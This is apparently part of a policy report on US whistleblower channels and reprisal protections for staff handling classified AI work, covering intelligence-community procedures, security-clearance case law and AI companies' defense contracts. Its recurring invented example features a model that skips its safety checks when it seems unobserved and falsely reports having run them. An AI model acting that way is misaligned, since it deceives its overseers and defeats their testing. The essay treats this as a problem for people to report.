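In both cases, someone outside the dispute could examine the secret evidence and had enough influence to get a response. Los Alamos could check Oak Ridge's arrangements by calculation. Drell's panel could inspect weapon designs on behalf of Congress, which controlled the budget. In the other two cases, GAO could also examine the secret evidence, but it didn't try to determine whether Teller or Woodruff was right about the physics. Its review of the missile test came more than four years after the flight.

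These features may not have caused the successes. The Oak Ridge warning was also the easiest to verify, and a fact that a few physicists can check in days will persuade people through almost any channel. Woodruff might have failed even with a better channel, because knowledgeable people at Livermore disagreed about the evidence.

Four known cases cannot show how often secrecy hides a danger. Historians know about them because somebody sued, filed a grievance, testified or told a memorable story afterward. If a manager buried a correct warning and no accident followed, or read a warning and quickly fixed the problem, the only record may still be classified. People outside these programs therefore cannot count either kind of case.

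## Which lawful channels can government staff use?

Roy Woodruff held back his letters about the X-ray laser because his laboratory's director objected to them. Federal law now gives government staff several ways to take a classified concern past a superior who objects, which vary by employer. Intelligence staff can take complaints to Congress through a procedure with deadlines, but it covers fewer kinds of complaints than the law for most other civilian employees.

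### Routes by employer

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian employees. It protects them when they disclose what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and ...". They can take classified evidence to an inspector general, an official their agency head has designated, or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees. The Act doesn't let them give classified information to the press.

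The Act excludes the CIA, the NSA, the FBI, ODNI and the Pentagon's other main intelligence agencies. It also lets the president exclude any office that mainly does foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work. Congress gave these employees their own reporting channel in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, with a nearly identical procedure.

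Under a separate law, commanders may not stop members of the armed forces from communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general. The law covers only lawful communication, so the classification rules still apply.

The U.S. Code specifies which inspector general serves each intelligence agency.

| Employer | Who can receive a classified concern | How it reaches Congress |
|---|---|---|
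| Civilian agency outside intelligence | Inspector general, Special Counsel or the agency's designated official | The employee can go directly if a non-intelligence agency classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
| Armed forces | Inspector general | The service member can contact any member of Congress, but can share secrets only with an authorized recipient |
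| NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies | The Defense Department's inspector general, directly or through the agency's own, or the intelligence community's | Urgent-concern procedure |
| FBI | The Justice Department's inspector general or the intelligence community's | Urgent-concern procedure |
| CIA | The CIA's inspector general or the intelligence community's | Urgent-concern procedure |

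Reporting routes outside the intelligence agencies can be too slow for the evaluator in the invented example, who has two weeks before the next training run. The Special Counsel has 45 days to assess a disclosure and can then require the agency head to investigate, which normally takes up to 60 more days. Under another section of the U.S. Code, an agency's inspector general may investigate a danger to public health and safety but doesn't have to.

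### The urgent-concern procedure

An urgent concern is a complaint that the law requires officials to pass to the congressional intelligence committees if an inspector general finds it credible. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an unofficial copy of the current statute, sets out these steps:

1. The employee files a written complaint with the inspector general and confirms that he or she intends to report it to Congress. If the employee can't submit it in writing, the inspector general must make a written record.
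2. The inspector general has 14 days from that confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the director of national intelligence.
4. The director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, and may add comments.
5. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or sends the director an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the director through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

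The director has no deadline for giving those instructions, and courts may not review any action that the director or the inspector general takes under the procedure. But employees may immediately tell any member of the intelligence committees, or the committees' staff, that they have filed a complaint and when they filed it.

The main type of urgent concern is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency". It must relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" of the federal government and be a matter of national security, "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". Lying to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, or willfully withholding one, also qualifies, as does reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

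According to a flow chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the procedure ends if the inspector general decides that a complaint doesn't meet this definition. Employees can go to the committees themselves only if the inspector general accepts that the complaint describes an urgent concern but doesn't find it credible. The office doesn't always keep these two tests separate. In one recent case, it decided that an alleged order to collect intelligence on Americans was not an urgent concern, partly because witnesses contradicted the complainant and no records supported the claim. Those are mostly reasons to doubt the complaint's credibility, but the decision meant that the employee couldn't take the complaint to Congress through this procedure.

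Few people use the procedure. From October 2025 through March 2026, the office recorded 318 complaints and seven urgent-concern submissions. It sent none of the seven to Congress. Three didn't meet the definition of an urgent concern, two came from people who weren't eligible, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire didn't forward it within seven days. Instead, his office asked the Justice Department whether he had to.

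The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2019), which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the Director of National Intelligence did not have to send Congress a whistleblower's complaint about the president, because it was not an "urgent concern" as the law defined the term. The Justice Department noted that the definition then covered only intelligence activities "within the responsibility and authority of the Director". The office read this to include activities the director supervises, but not wrongdoing outside any intelligence activity or outside the intelligence community, and later defended this reading in a letter to the inspectors general. It argued that the president is not part of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and that the complainant seemed to have relied on White House officials and press accounts, not on an intelligence operation.

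That was a reasonable reading of the words, but it meant that a department under the president had decided that officials could lawfully keep a complaint about the president from Congress. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) protested that the opinion had effectively overruled Atkinson and warned that it could seriously undermine whistleblowers.

The complaint still reached the committees in late September, about six weeks after the employee filed it. Atkinson had told them it existed, and newspapers had begun to report on it. The complaint helped start Trump's first impeachment, which ended in a Senate acquittal, according to PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*.

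In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to an updated Congressional Research Service report (2021). Later that year Congress removed the requirement that the activity fall under the director's authority. After these changes, the Justice Department could no longer overrule an inspector general as it did in 2019. However, the problem must still relate to an intelligence activity, and the president can still dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did with Atkinson in April 2020. The law now requires the president to give the intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days before a removal takes effect.

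### The 2025 complaint about Gabbard's office

In May 2025 another intelligence employee alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned the conduct of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, who denied any wrongdoing. News outlets citing anonymous sources reported that it stemmed from an intercepted call in which two foreigners mentioned someone close to Trump. The Associated Press could not immediately confirm those reports (*Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026).

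On June 4 Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, determined that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she couldn't tell whether they were credible. The employee therefore had the right to go to the committees, and asked on June 6 for instructions on how to do so. Three days later Johnson received new evidence and concluded that the allegation about the intelligence report did not appear credible. She still couldn't assess the one about the lawyers. Her new conclusion did not affect the employee's right to approach Congress.

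The instructions took almost eight months. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, became inspector general in October and also pressed for them. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* reports that the explanations in Fox's letter to the committees included the complaint's complex classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes at ODNI. Even ODNI's general counsel, Jack Dever, couldn't read the complaint until December 1. The White House Counsel then reviewed whether to claim executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential.

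Gabbard approved delivery of the complaint on January 30, 2026. On February 2, Fox began taking copies to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in Congress and on the intelligence committees. They could read the complaint but had to return it. The full committees did not receive it.

Gabbard's defenders had some good arguments. PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reports that Fox wrote he would probably not have found the complaint urgent, but he respected his predecessor's decision. He also called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, read the complaint and agreed that it wasn't credible. Gabbard said that nobody had told her until December 4 that she needed to give instructions, and that she then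 acted immediately. The requests had gone to her office's lawyers, so her account could be true even though the inspector general had been asking since June.

The employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit, disputed much of this in a letter to Dever. They said their client had kept compartmented information out of the original one-page complaint and supplied it only when investigators asked. They argued that the director may decide how an employee contacts the committees securely, but not whether the employee may contact them. They also said their client first learned of Johnson's second finding from Fox's letter, although the statute requires notice of each action within three days.

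Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the law required Gabbard to send Congress the complaint within 21 days. She replied that the limit applies only to complaints an inspector general finds both urgent and apparently credible, according to Martina, in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*. She was probably right. The statute is a little ambiguous, but employees would have little need for a separate route for complaints an inspector general doesn't find credible if officials had to forward those complaints anyway.

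That argument doesn't excuse the delay in giving instructions. The official whose conduct was at issue controlled the employee's access to Congress, and no deadline forced her to act. The dispute continued after Fox delivered the complaint. In February Gabbard's office warned the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information while briefing lawmakers. On February 24 Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House committee, wrote that the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees. They also complained that officials had cited executive privilege to withhold the unredacted intelligence report (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

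The public can't judge whether the allegations were true. Even if they were baseless, the case shows that an employee can follow every step and still wait months to speak to the committees.

### Would the evaluator's finding qualify?

The evaluator believes that a model skips its safety checks when it seems unobserved, and her manager blames the length of the tasks. Whether she can use the urgent-concern procedure depends first on where she works. If the NSA ran the project, she would be eligible, and building a model for intelligence work would plausibly count as an intelligence activity. If the Energy Department ran it outside the department's intelligence office, she probably wouldn't be eligible. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community recently turned away someone who accused a defense contractor of misusing Top Secret information, because the person's employer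 was outside the intelligence community. The office referred the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

If the evaluator works for the NSA, she doesn't need to show that anyone broke a law, because the definition lists a "problem" and a "deficiency" separately from a violation of law. A model that falsely reports having run its safety checks is deficient in the ordinary sense of the word. How serious the deficiency is depends on how the project plans to use the model.

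The statute excludes differences of opinion only if they're about public policy. Her manager could say that they have a difference of opinion, but it's about why a model behaved as it did, which an experiment could settle. Whether the project should start its next training run before that experiment is done is closer to a policy question, because it depends on how much risk the project should accept. So she'd have a better chance if she reported that the model falsifies its safety reports and that the project won't test her manager's explanation. If she complained only that the project was moving too fast, an inspector general could easily reject her complaint as a policy dispute.

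Her finding should qualify under the statute's wording if the project is an intelligence activity. But an inspector general might treat the decision not to rerun the tests as an ordinary management judgment, and she couldn't appeal to a court.

She would also have trouble proving the complaint was credible. The inspector general would have 14 days to assess a disputed experiment, probably without staff who could repeat it. Fox's office reports that it can't directly access most records outside ODNI. It often has to get them through parts of an agency that may be close to the people under investigation, or even run by them. In another recent case, it received more evidence only after the 14 days had passed.

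An inspector general could therefore easily conclude, as Johnson did in 2025, that there was no way to tell whether the complaint was credible. The evaluator could then approach the committees herself, but only after the director told her how, and the training run would probably have started by then. Within two weeks, she can certainly tell the committees' staff that she has filed a complaint. She couldn't describe the finding, but the staff could start asking the inspector general about the complaint.

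She would have a stronger case if the project had told Congress that the model reliably runs its checks. A false statement to Congress about a material fact qualifies even if the underlying problem is only a technical disagreement.

### The civilian danger test

The Whistleblower Protection Act's danger standard suits AI safety concerns better than the urgent-concern definition in some ways. The danger doesn't have to come from an intelligence activity. Since 2012 the Act has also covered disclosures about lawful policy decisions if the employee reasonably believes the disclosures show a substantial and specific danger. The urgent-concern definition has no such exception. A civilian researcher could therefore challenge the decision to start the training run as well as her manager's interpretation of the test.

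She would still have to show that the danger was "substantial and specific". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employee could probably meet that standard if a model already controlled safety equipment at a power station and skipped its checks. But the evaluator's model is still in testing, and the harm she fears might come from a later model that nobody has trained yet, so her manager could plausibly call it speculation.

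Intelligence staff can also report a danger to the intelligence community's inspector general as an ordinary complaint, which doesn't have to meet the urgent-concern definition. But they then lose the 14-day deadline and their own route to the committees. The inspector general could still escalate the concern, and would have to report it to the director immediately if it revealed a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem. The director would then have seven days to send that report to the committees.

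### The director's two jobs

Jay Clayton became director of national intelligence on August 3, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Since October 4 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force. If the evaluator complained to the intelligence community's inspector general, Clayton would forward her complaint to Congress with any comments or tell her how to contact the committees herself. He could also block an investigation by the inspector general if he determined it necessary to protect vital national security interests, but he would have to give the committees his reasons within seven days.

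In September, Clayton argued against pausing AI development because other countries are continuing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A complaint about AI could easily raise the same question, though there is no public evidence that he has obstructed one.

Under the 1998 Act, an agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence instead. The statute that governs complaints sent straight to the director has no equivalent rule for the director's own conflicts. An NSA employee could try to avoid Clayton by filing with the Defense Department's inspector general, who would send a credible complaint to the secretary of defense. But the Pentagon also has a seat on the task force, and if the secretary decided that this created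 a conflict of interest, the inspector general would have to send the complaint to Clayton.

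## How well are those who use the channels protected?

An intelligence employee who takes a concern to an inspector general may be accusing the people who control her job and security clearance. US law forbids them from punishing her for it. But if they do, she usually can't sue, and the head of her agency decides whether she gets a remedy.

Most other civilian employees are better protected. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, they can take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that can order an agency to reinstate them, and they can appeal its decisions to a federal court. President Obama issued his own directive because Congress had repeatedly failed to extend the Act to intelligence staff, according to *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012).

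### Directive 19

The White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), usually called Presidential Policy Directive 19, forbids officials from dismissing, demoting or reassigning intelligence staff, or ordering them to have a psychiatric examination, in retaliation for a protected disclosure. It also forbids officials in any agency from taking away an employee's access to classified information for that reason.

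A disclosure is protected if it goes to a supervisor in the employee's chain of command, the agency head, an inspector general or the director of national intelligence. It can concern the same wrongdoing and dangers that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers, and urgent-concern complaints are also protected. So the evaluator in the invented example could be protected as soon as she tells her manager about the skipped safety checks, if she reasonably believes they show a substantial and specific danger. She wouldn't be protected for telling an engineer in another compartment.

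If she suffered a reprisal, her agency's inspector general would investigate and could recommend reinstatement, back pay, damages or a reconsideration of her clearance. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but can reject it. She could then ask for an external review panel of three inspectors general, none of them from the office that handled her case. The intelligence community's inspector general chairs the panel and decides whether to convene it. Under the directive, the panel has 180 days to finish. The agency head then has 90 days to report how he or she responded, and if no report arrives, the director of national intelligence tells the president.

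| Body | What it can do about a reprisal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's inspector general | Investigate and recommend a remedy | The agency head decides |
| External review panel | Review the agency's decision and recommend a remedy | The panel may never convene, and the agency head still decides |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Order reinstatement and back pay | Closed to most intelligence staff, and cannot judge the reasons for revoking a clearance |
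| Federal courts | Review the board's decisions | Generally closed to reprisal claims by intelligence staff |

Some dismissals fall outside the directive. For example, it doesn't apply when the CIA's director uses a special statutory power to dismiss staff, provided the director personally determines that other procedures would be inconsistent with national security and promptly notifies the inspector general.

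Advocates disagreed about how strong these protections were. *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from the watchdog group POGO, praised the directive's "significant remedies". Whistleblower Network News objected that the panel's findings go back to the agency head, who also has the legal authority to revoke clearances. Both descriptions are accurate, since the written remedies are generous but an official who may have approved the reprisal decides whether to grant them.

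### What Congress added

Any later president could have withdrawn the directive, but Congress put much of it into statute in 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (2014) describes the law as codifying and expanding some of the directive's protections, and as treating job reprisals and clearance reprisals differently in enforcement.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* bans job reprisals at the main intelligence agencies but not at the FBI, whose staff have separate protections. It leaves enforcement to the president, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Title 50, §3234*. A separate statute forbids agencies to revoke clearances in reprisal. But an agency can defend itself by showing that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, and the reviewer must give great deference to the agency's view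 of the security threat. Congress later also wrote the external review panel into law.

These protections do not give intelligence staff a clear right to sue. Directive 19 expressly creates no right enforceable in court, and the clearance statute does not authorize lawsuits over the merits of a clearance decision. The Supreme Court had already made such lawsuits very difficult.

### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

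Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the parties disputed whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, couldn't review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, which people outside the agency aren't equipped to second-guess. The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance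 and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. The Court left Congress free to provide for fuller review.

Egan's case concerned the powers of one tribunal, and he was not a whistleblower, but lower courts have since applied the ruling much more widely. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, a law-firm alert, describes two federal appeals courts that refused to hear discrimination and retaliation claims because the claims depended on revoked clearances. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of Jason Lee, whose clearance the FBI revoked after he failed three polygraph examinations. The FBI then fired him because his job required a clearance. Lee argued that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and constitutionally protected speech. Judge Katsas (2024) wrote for the court that *Egan* barred judges from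 reviewing these claims, including the constitutional ones.

Suppose the evaluator files a complaint, and a month later the security office revokes her clearance, citing her failure to report a foreign contact. Her agency then dismisses her. Dismissing her for the complaint would be unlawful, but the agency can truthfully say that it dismissed her because she no longer had a clearance. A court won't decide whether the foreign contact was the real reason for the revocation. She would also struggle to find similar work elsewhere, because other classified projects need cleared staff too.

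Gilchrist (2017) concludes that such employees are left "completely without recourse" and argues that judges are perfectly able to decide their claims, which are usually ordinary ones of discrimination or retaliation. The best reply is that a judge can't easily separate the agency's motive from the merits of its decision. To decide whether the foreign contact was a pretext, a judge would probably have to ask how serious it was. The judge in a case about Hegab, an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave much the same reason for refusing to intervene, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is "Prohibited"*.

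That reply is strongest when the security file is the only evidence. It is weaker if a manager has sent an email calling an employee a troublemaker and asking for their clearance to be revoked, since a judge could understand the email without counterintelligence expertise. Under the broad reading of *Egan*, the employee may never get to show the email to a judge.

An agency can also suspend a clearance without revoking it. National Security Law Firm's *Security Clearance Authority Has Become a Retaliation Tool* warns that a suspension can last months or years, sometimes without pay, and often produces no final decision that the employee could appeal. The firm advertises for clients with suspended clearances, so its claim that agencies delay deliberately deserves some skepticism, but the delay harms employees even if it isn't deliberate.

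### The revocations of 2025

President Trump used clearances more openly against critics in 2025. On his first day back in office, he revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he ordered agencies to do the same to a list of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence.

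Directive 19 protects only those who report through official channels. It would have helped few of these people, because the accusations against them mostly concerned public statements or past work. Many no longer had a government job to lose. But Zaid represents intelligence whistleblowers and was on the legal team for the employee who filed the 2019 complaint about Ukraine. Few private lawyers can lawfully hear a classified complaint, so revoking one lawyer's clearance can leave several employees without advice.

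Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali issued a preliminary injunction in his favor. Ali found that the government had revoked the clearance without the individual assessment it normally makes. The government could still revoke it for other reasons through the usual process. Other judges in Washington had already blocked presidential orders against law firms that included suspending their lawyers' clearances.

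These rulings suggest a limit on *Egan*, in that judges may be willing to act when officials skip the expert assessment that *Egan* requires courts to respect. That would be little help to the evaluator, because her agency would presumably send her a formal notice, cite the foreign contact and give her a chance to respond.

### How often do complainants win?

The newest figures cover six reprisal investigations that the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community completed between October 2025 and March 2026. The office found five of the claims unsubstantiated, including two from CIA employees who said they had suffered reprisals for disclosures that included urgent-concern complaints. It partly substantiated the sixth, from an ODNI employee who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions, and sent ODNI one recommendation. Four of the six case numbers begin with "23",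 which suggests that those investigations had been open for at least two years.

The external review panels look even slower. The office received five new requests in those six months, closed three and was still evaluating 28. At that pace it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even with no new requests. In February 2026 the office moved the program to its lawyers, partly to speed it up. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) counts eight whistleblower-retaliation cases in the six months to September 2025, but that count alone doesn't establish how many employees were right.

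An older review covered many more cases. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported that staff of the intelligence community's inspector general had examined about 190 reprisal claims at six agencies, dating from 2010 to 2016, and that the agencies had ruled for the employee in only one. The office's leadership stopped the review before it was finished, reportedly because one of the inspectors was suing the CIA as a whistleblower. The leadership could reasonably have asked someone else to check the work, but the lawsuit was a poor reason never to complete it. Some of the claims predate Directive 19, and some were still undecided, so the review doesn't give a reliable success rate for the current system.

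A 2020 GAO study of six intelligence inspectors general found that their offices had received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations. Those figures cover complaints of every kind, so they don't show what share of reprisal claims succeed. The study is better evidence of delay, since 87 of the investigations were still open in August 2019 and had been running for an average of 589 days.

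A low substantiation rate may mean that few claimants suffered reprisals, or that many did but investigators could not prove it. If 100 employees claim reprisal and investigators substantiate five claims, there may have been only five reprisals. There may also have been 50, of which investigators could prove one in ten because managers rarely write down an unlawful motive. The rate also depends on who files. Some employees facing discipline for poor work file weak claims, while others with strong claims never file because they expect to lose.

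One success in roughly 190 is still hard to explain by weak claims alone. Almost every employee would have to have been mistaken or dishonest, and the agencies were largely judging themselves during this period. Independent investigators could test whether the claims were weak by reopening a random sample of the rejected ones with full access to the files. Until someone does that, the figures are decent evidence that employees seldom win, but much weaker evidence of how often they deserve to win.

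### Inspectors general after January 2025

All these procedures depend on inspectors general who are willing to find against powerful officials. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, who handles complaints from NSA staff. He didn't give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because Trump could give notice and remove them again.

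Supporters of a strong presidency argue that an elected president should be able to choose the officials who work under him, including inspectors general. But after Reyes's ruling, an inspector general deciding whether to back an employee against a favored program knows that the notice rule may delay the inspector general's own dismissal by a month at most.

Fox, the former Gabbard aide who is now the intelligence community's inspector general, decides whether an external review panel convenes. In its latest report, his office promises "unwavering independence" but also describes its core duties as aligned with the president's priorities for government accountability. Nothing in the public record shows that he has suppressed a reprisal claim, and he pressed Gabbard's office to let the 2025 complaint go to Congress. But an employee whose warning could slow an AI project the president wants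 might reasonably hesitate to rely on him.

Former colleagues can vouch for an inspector general's character, but that is limited evidence of how she handled a particular complaint. Greenblatt (2026), in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, called Fox's acting predecessor, Tamara Johnson, "above reproach". Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, acknowledged that he didn't know the facts of the complaint she had handled.

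### The NSA's missing language

Some inspectors general still criticize their own agencies in public. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), published on August 18, found that the agency was breaking a rule that Congress has put in almost every annual spending law since 1988. Under the rule, agencies may not spend money to implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement with employees unless the agreement states that it doesn't override their rights to report to Congress or an inspector general.

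The investigators found five nondisclosure agreements that the NSA had written itself. One mentioned whistleblower protections but lacked the current wording, and the other four didn't mention them. Another five documents weren't labeled as nondisclosure agreements but implied a duty of secrecy, and they also lacked the required language. There may be more, because the NSA had no list of its agreements and no office in charge of them.

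The electronic forms for compartments are the most relevant to a secret AI project. Before entering a compartment, staff acknowledge a briefing sheet on screen, and that acknowledgment serves as their nondisclosure agreement. Individual offices write the sheets from a template that lacked the required language. The inspector general warned that people who sign this way may not realize they can still report concerns.

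The omission doesn't cancel anyone's rights. New NSA employees also sign the two standard government forms, SF-312 and Form 4414, which contain the missing language, and they take yearly whistleblower training. The omission was probably due to neglect, since the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had already alerted the NSA to possible problems and the agency hadn't made the necessary changes. It has now agreed to all three of the evaluation's recommendations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the nuclear regulator's agreements with employees also broke the law on whistleblower language.

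### A secrecy agreement for the whole government

The NSA report appeared while the Trump administration was considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for the entire federal workforce, a plan that had drawn criticism from both parties, according to Government Executive (2026). The Office of Personnel Management published the proposal on May 27. Agencies could choose whether to use the agreement, and those that did would give it to new and current employees.

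The draft nondisclosure agreement for federal workers would cover much more than classified information, including nonpublic information about "internal agency operations" and "any sensitive, pre-decisional or deliberative material" that "should not be disclosed under applicable law". Violators could face dismissal, a ban on future federal employment, and civil and criminal penalties, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration demands federal worker NDAs in new crackdown on leaks*.

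OPM argues that the agreement would only have employees acknowledge duties they already have. It said leaks about immigration raids and the January military raid in Venezuela had endangered lives. Its director, Scott Kupor, said private companies routinely require such agreements. The draft states that employees keep their right to make whistleblower disclosures (NPR's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs*).

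The words "under applicable law" give OPM's reading some support, since they seem to limit the agreement to information the law already protects. But an employee would have to know which law applies. Moynihan's *Trump wants all federal employees to sign NDAs* argues that "pre-decisional" material could include almost any conversation between a career employee and a political appointee. Ray Limon, a former federal personnel official, told NPR he expected the wording to cause confusion and discourage lawful disclosures. Whistleblower Aid's *Trump Proposed NDA for Federal Employees Designed to Purge the Federal Workforce* (2026) conceded that the rule might seem "relatively harmless" on its own, but described it as part of an effort to build a workforce loyal to the president.

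The agreement could make AI safety staff cautious even about work that nobody has classified. A researcher at the Commerce Department's testing center might write an unclassified, plainly pre-decisional memo arguing that a model needs more tests before an agency adopts it. She could still take the memo to an inspector general if it showed a substantial and specific danger, but she might hesitate to discuss it with a university colleague, even if no law forbade that.

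The proposal was still pending in September, when Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill in response. The bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if their agencies disciplined them for violating a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). A right to sue would be a real gain for employees who now depend on their agency head's goodwill. But an agency could revoke an employee's clearance instead of citing the agreement, and *Egan* would probably keep that decision out of court unless Congress also specifically told courts to review clearance decisions.

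## What rules bind and protect cleared staff at AI companies?

Most people who build advanced AI models work for companies, and many would still do so if the government ran a secret project through contractors. A contractor's employee who holds a security clearance owes secrecy to both the government and the employer. A patchwork of laws protects these employees against reprisal, and which law applies depends largely on which agency the contractor works for.

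### Which AI companies do classified work

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Anthropic was missing, although it had been the first advanced AI company on the government's classified networks and at the national laboratories, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

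Courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A California court found in August that one designation unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two to one at the end of September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Other AI companies have presumably noticed the consequences of Anthropic's objections, and an employer that fears losing a contract has a reason not to pass on an employee's warning.

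OpenAI has said the most about its cleared staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared engineers will help the government use the company's models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The company also says it controls the models' safeguards and could end the contract if the government broke its terms. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether being "in the loop" lets researchers stop a dangerous use or only advise against it.

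Google appears to have less control. Its agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives it no veto over the government's decisions, according to Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If a cleared Google researcher objected that removing a filter was dangerous, she would be opposing something her employer had agreed to help with.

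### The Google employees' letter

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and create a permanent ethics board with employee members, Quartz (2026) reported.

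Google signed the deal the same day. In a memo the next day, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff that the company had "proudly" worked with defense departments since its earliest days. He pointed to earlier classified projects in cybersecurity and translation, and noted that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. The point about open-source AI has some force against trying to keep AI out of classified operations altogether, but it doesn't address the complaint that Google's staff can't see how the military uses Google's models.

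In 2018, protests by Google staff led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that the new letter had about a thousand signatures, but that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. Opponents then began asking for more transparency and oversight instead. Some DeepMind staff later resigned over military work, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

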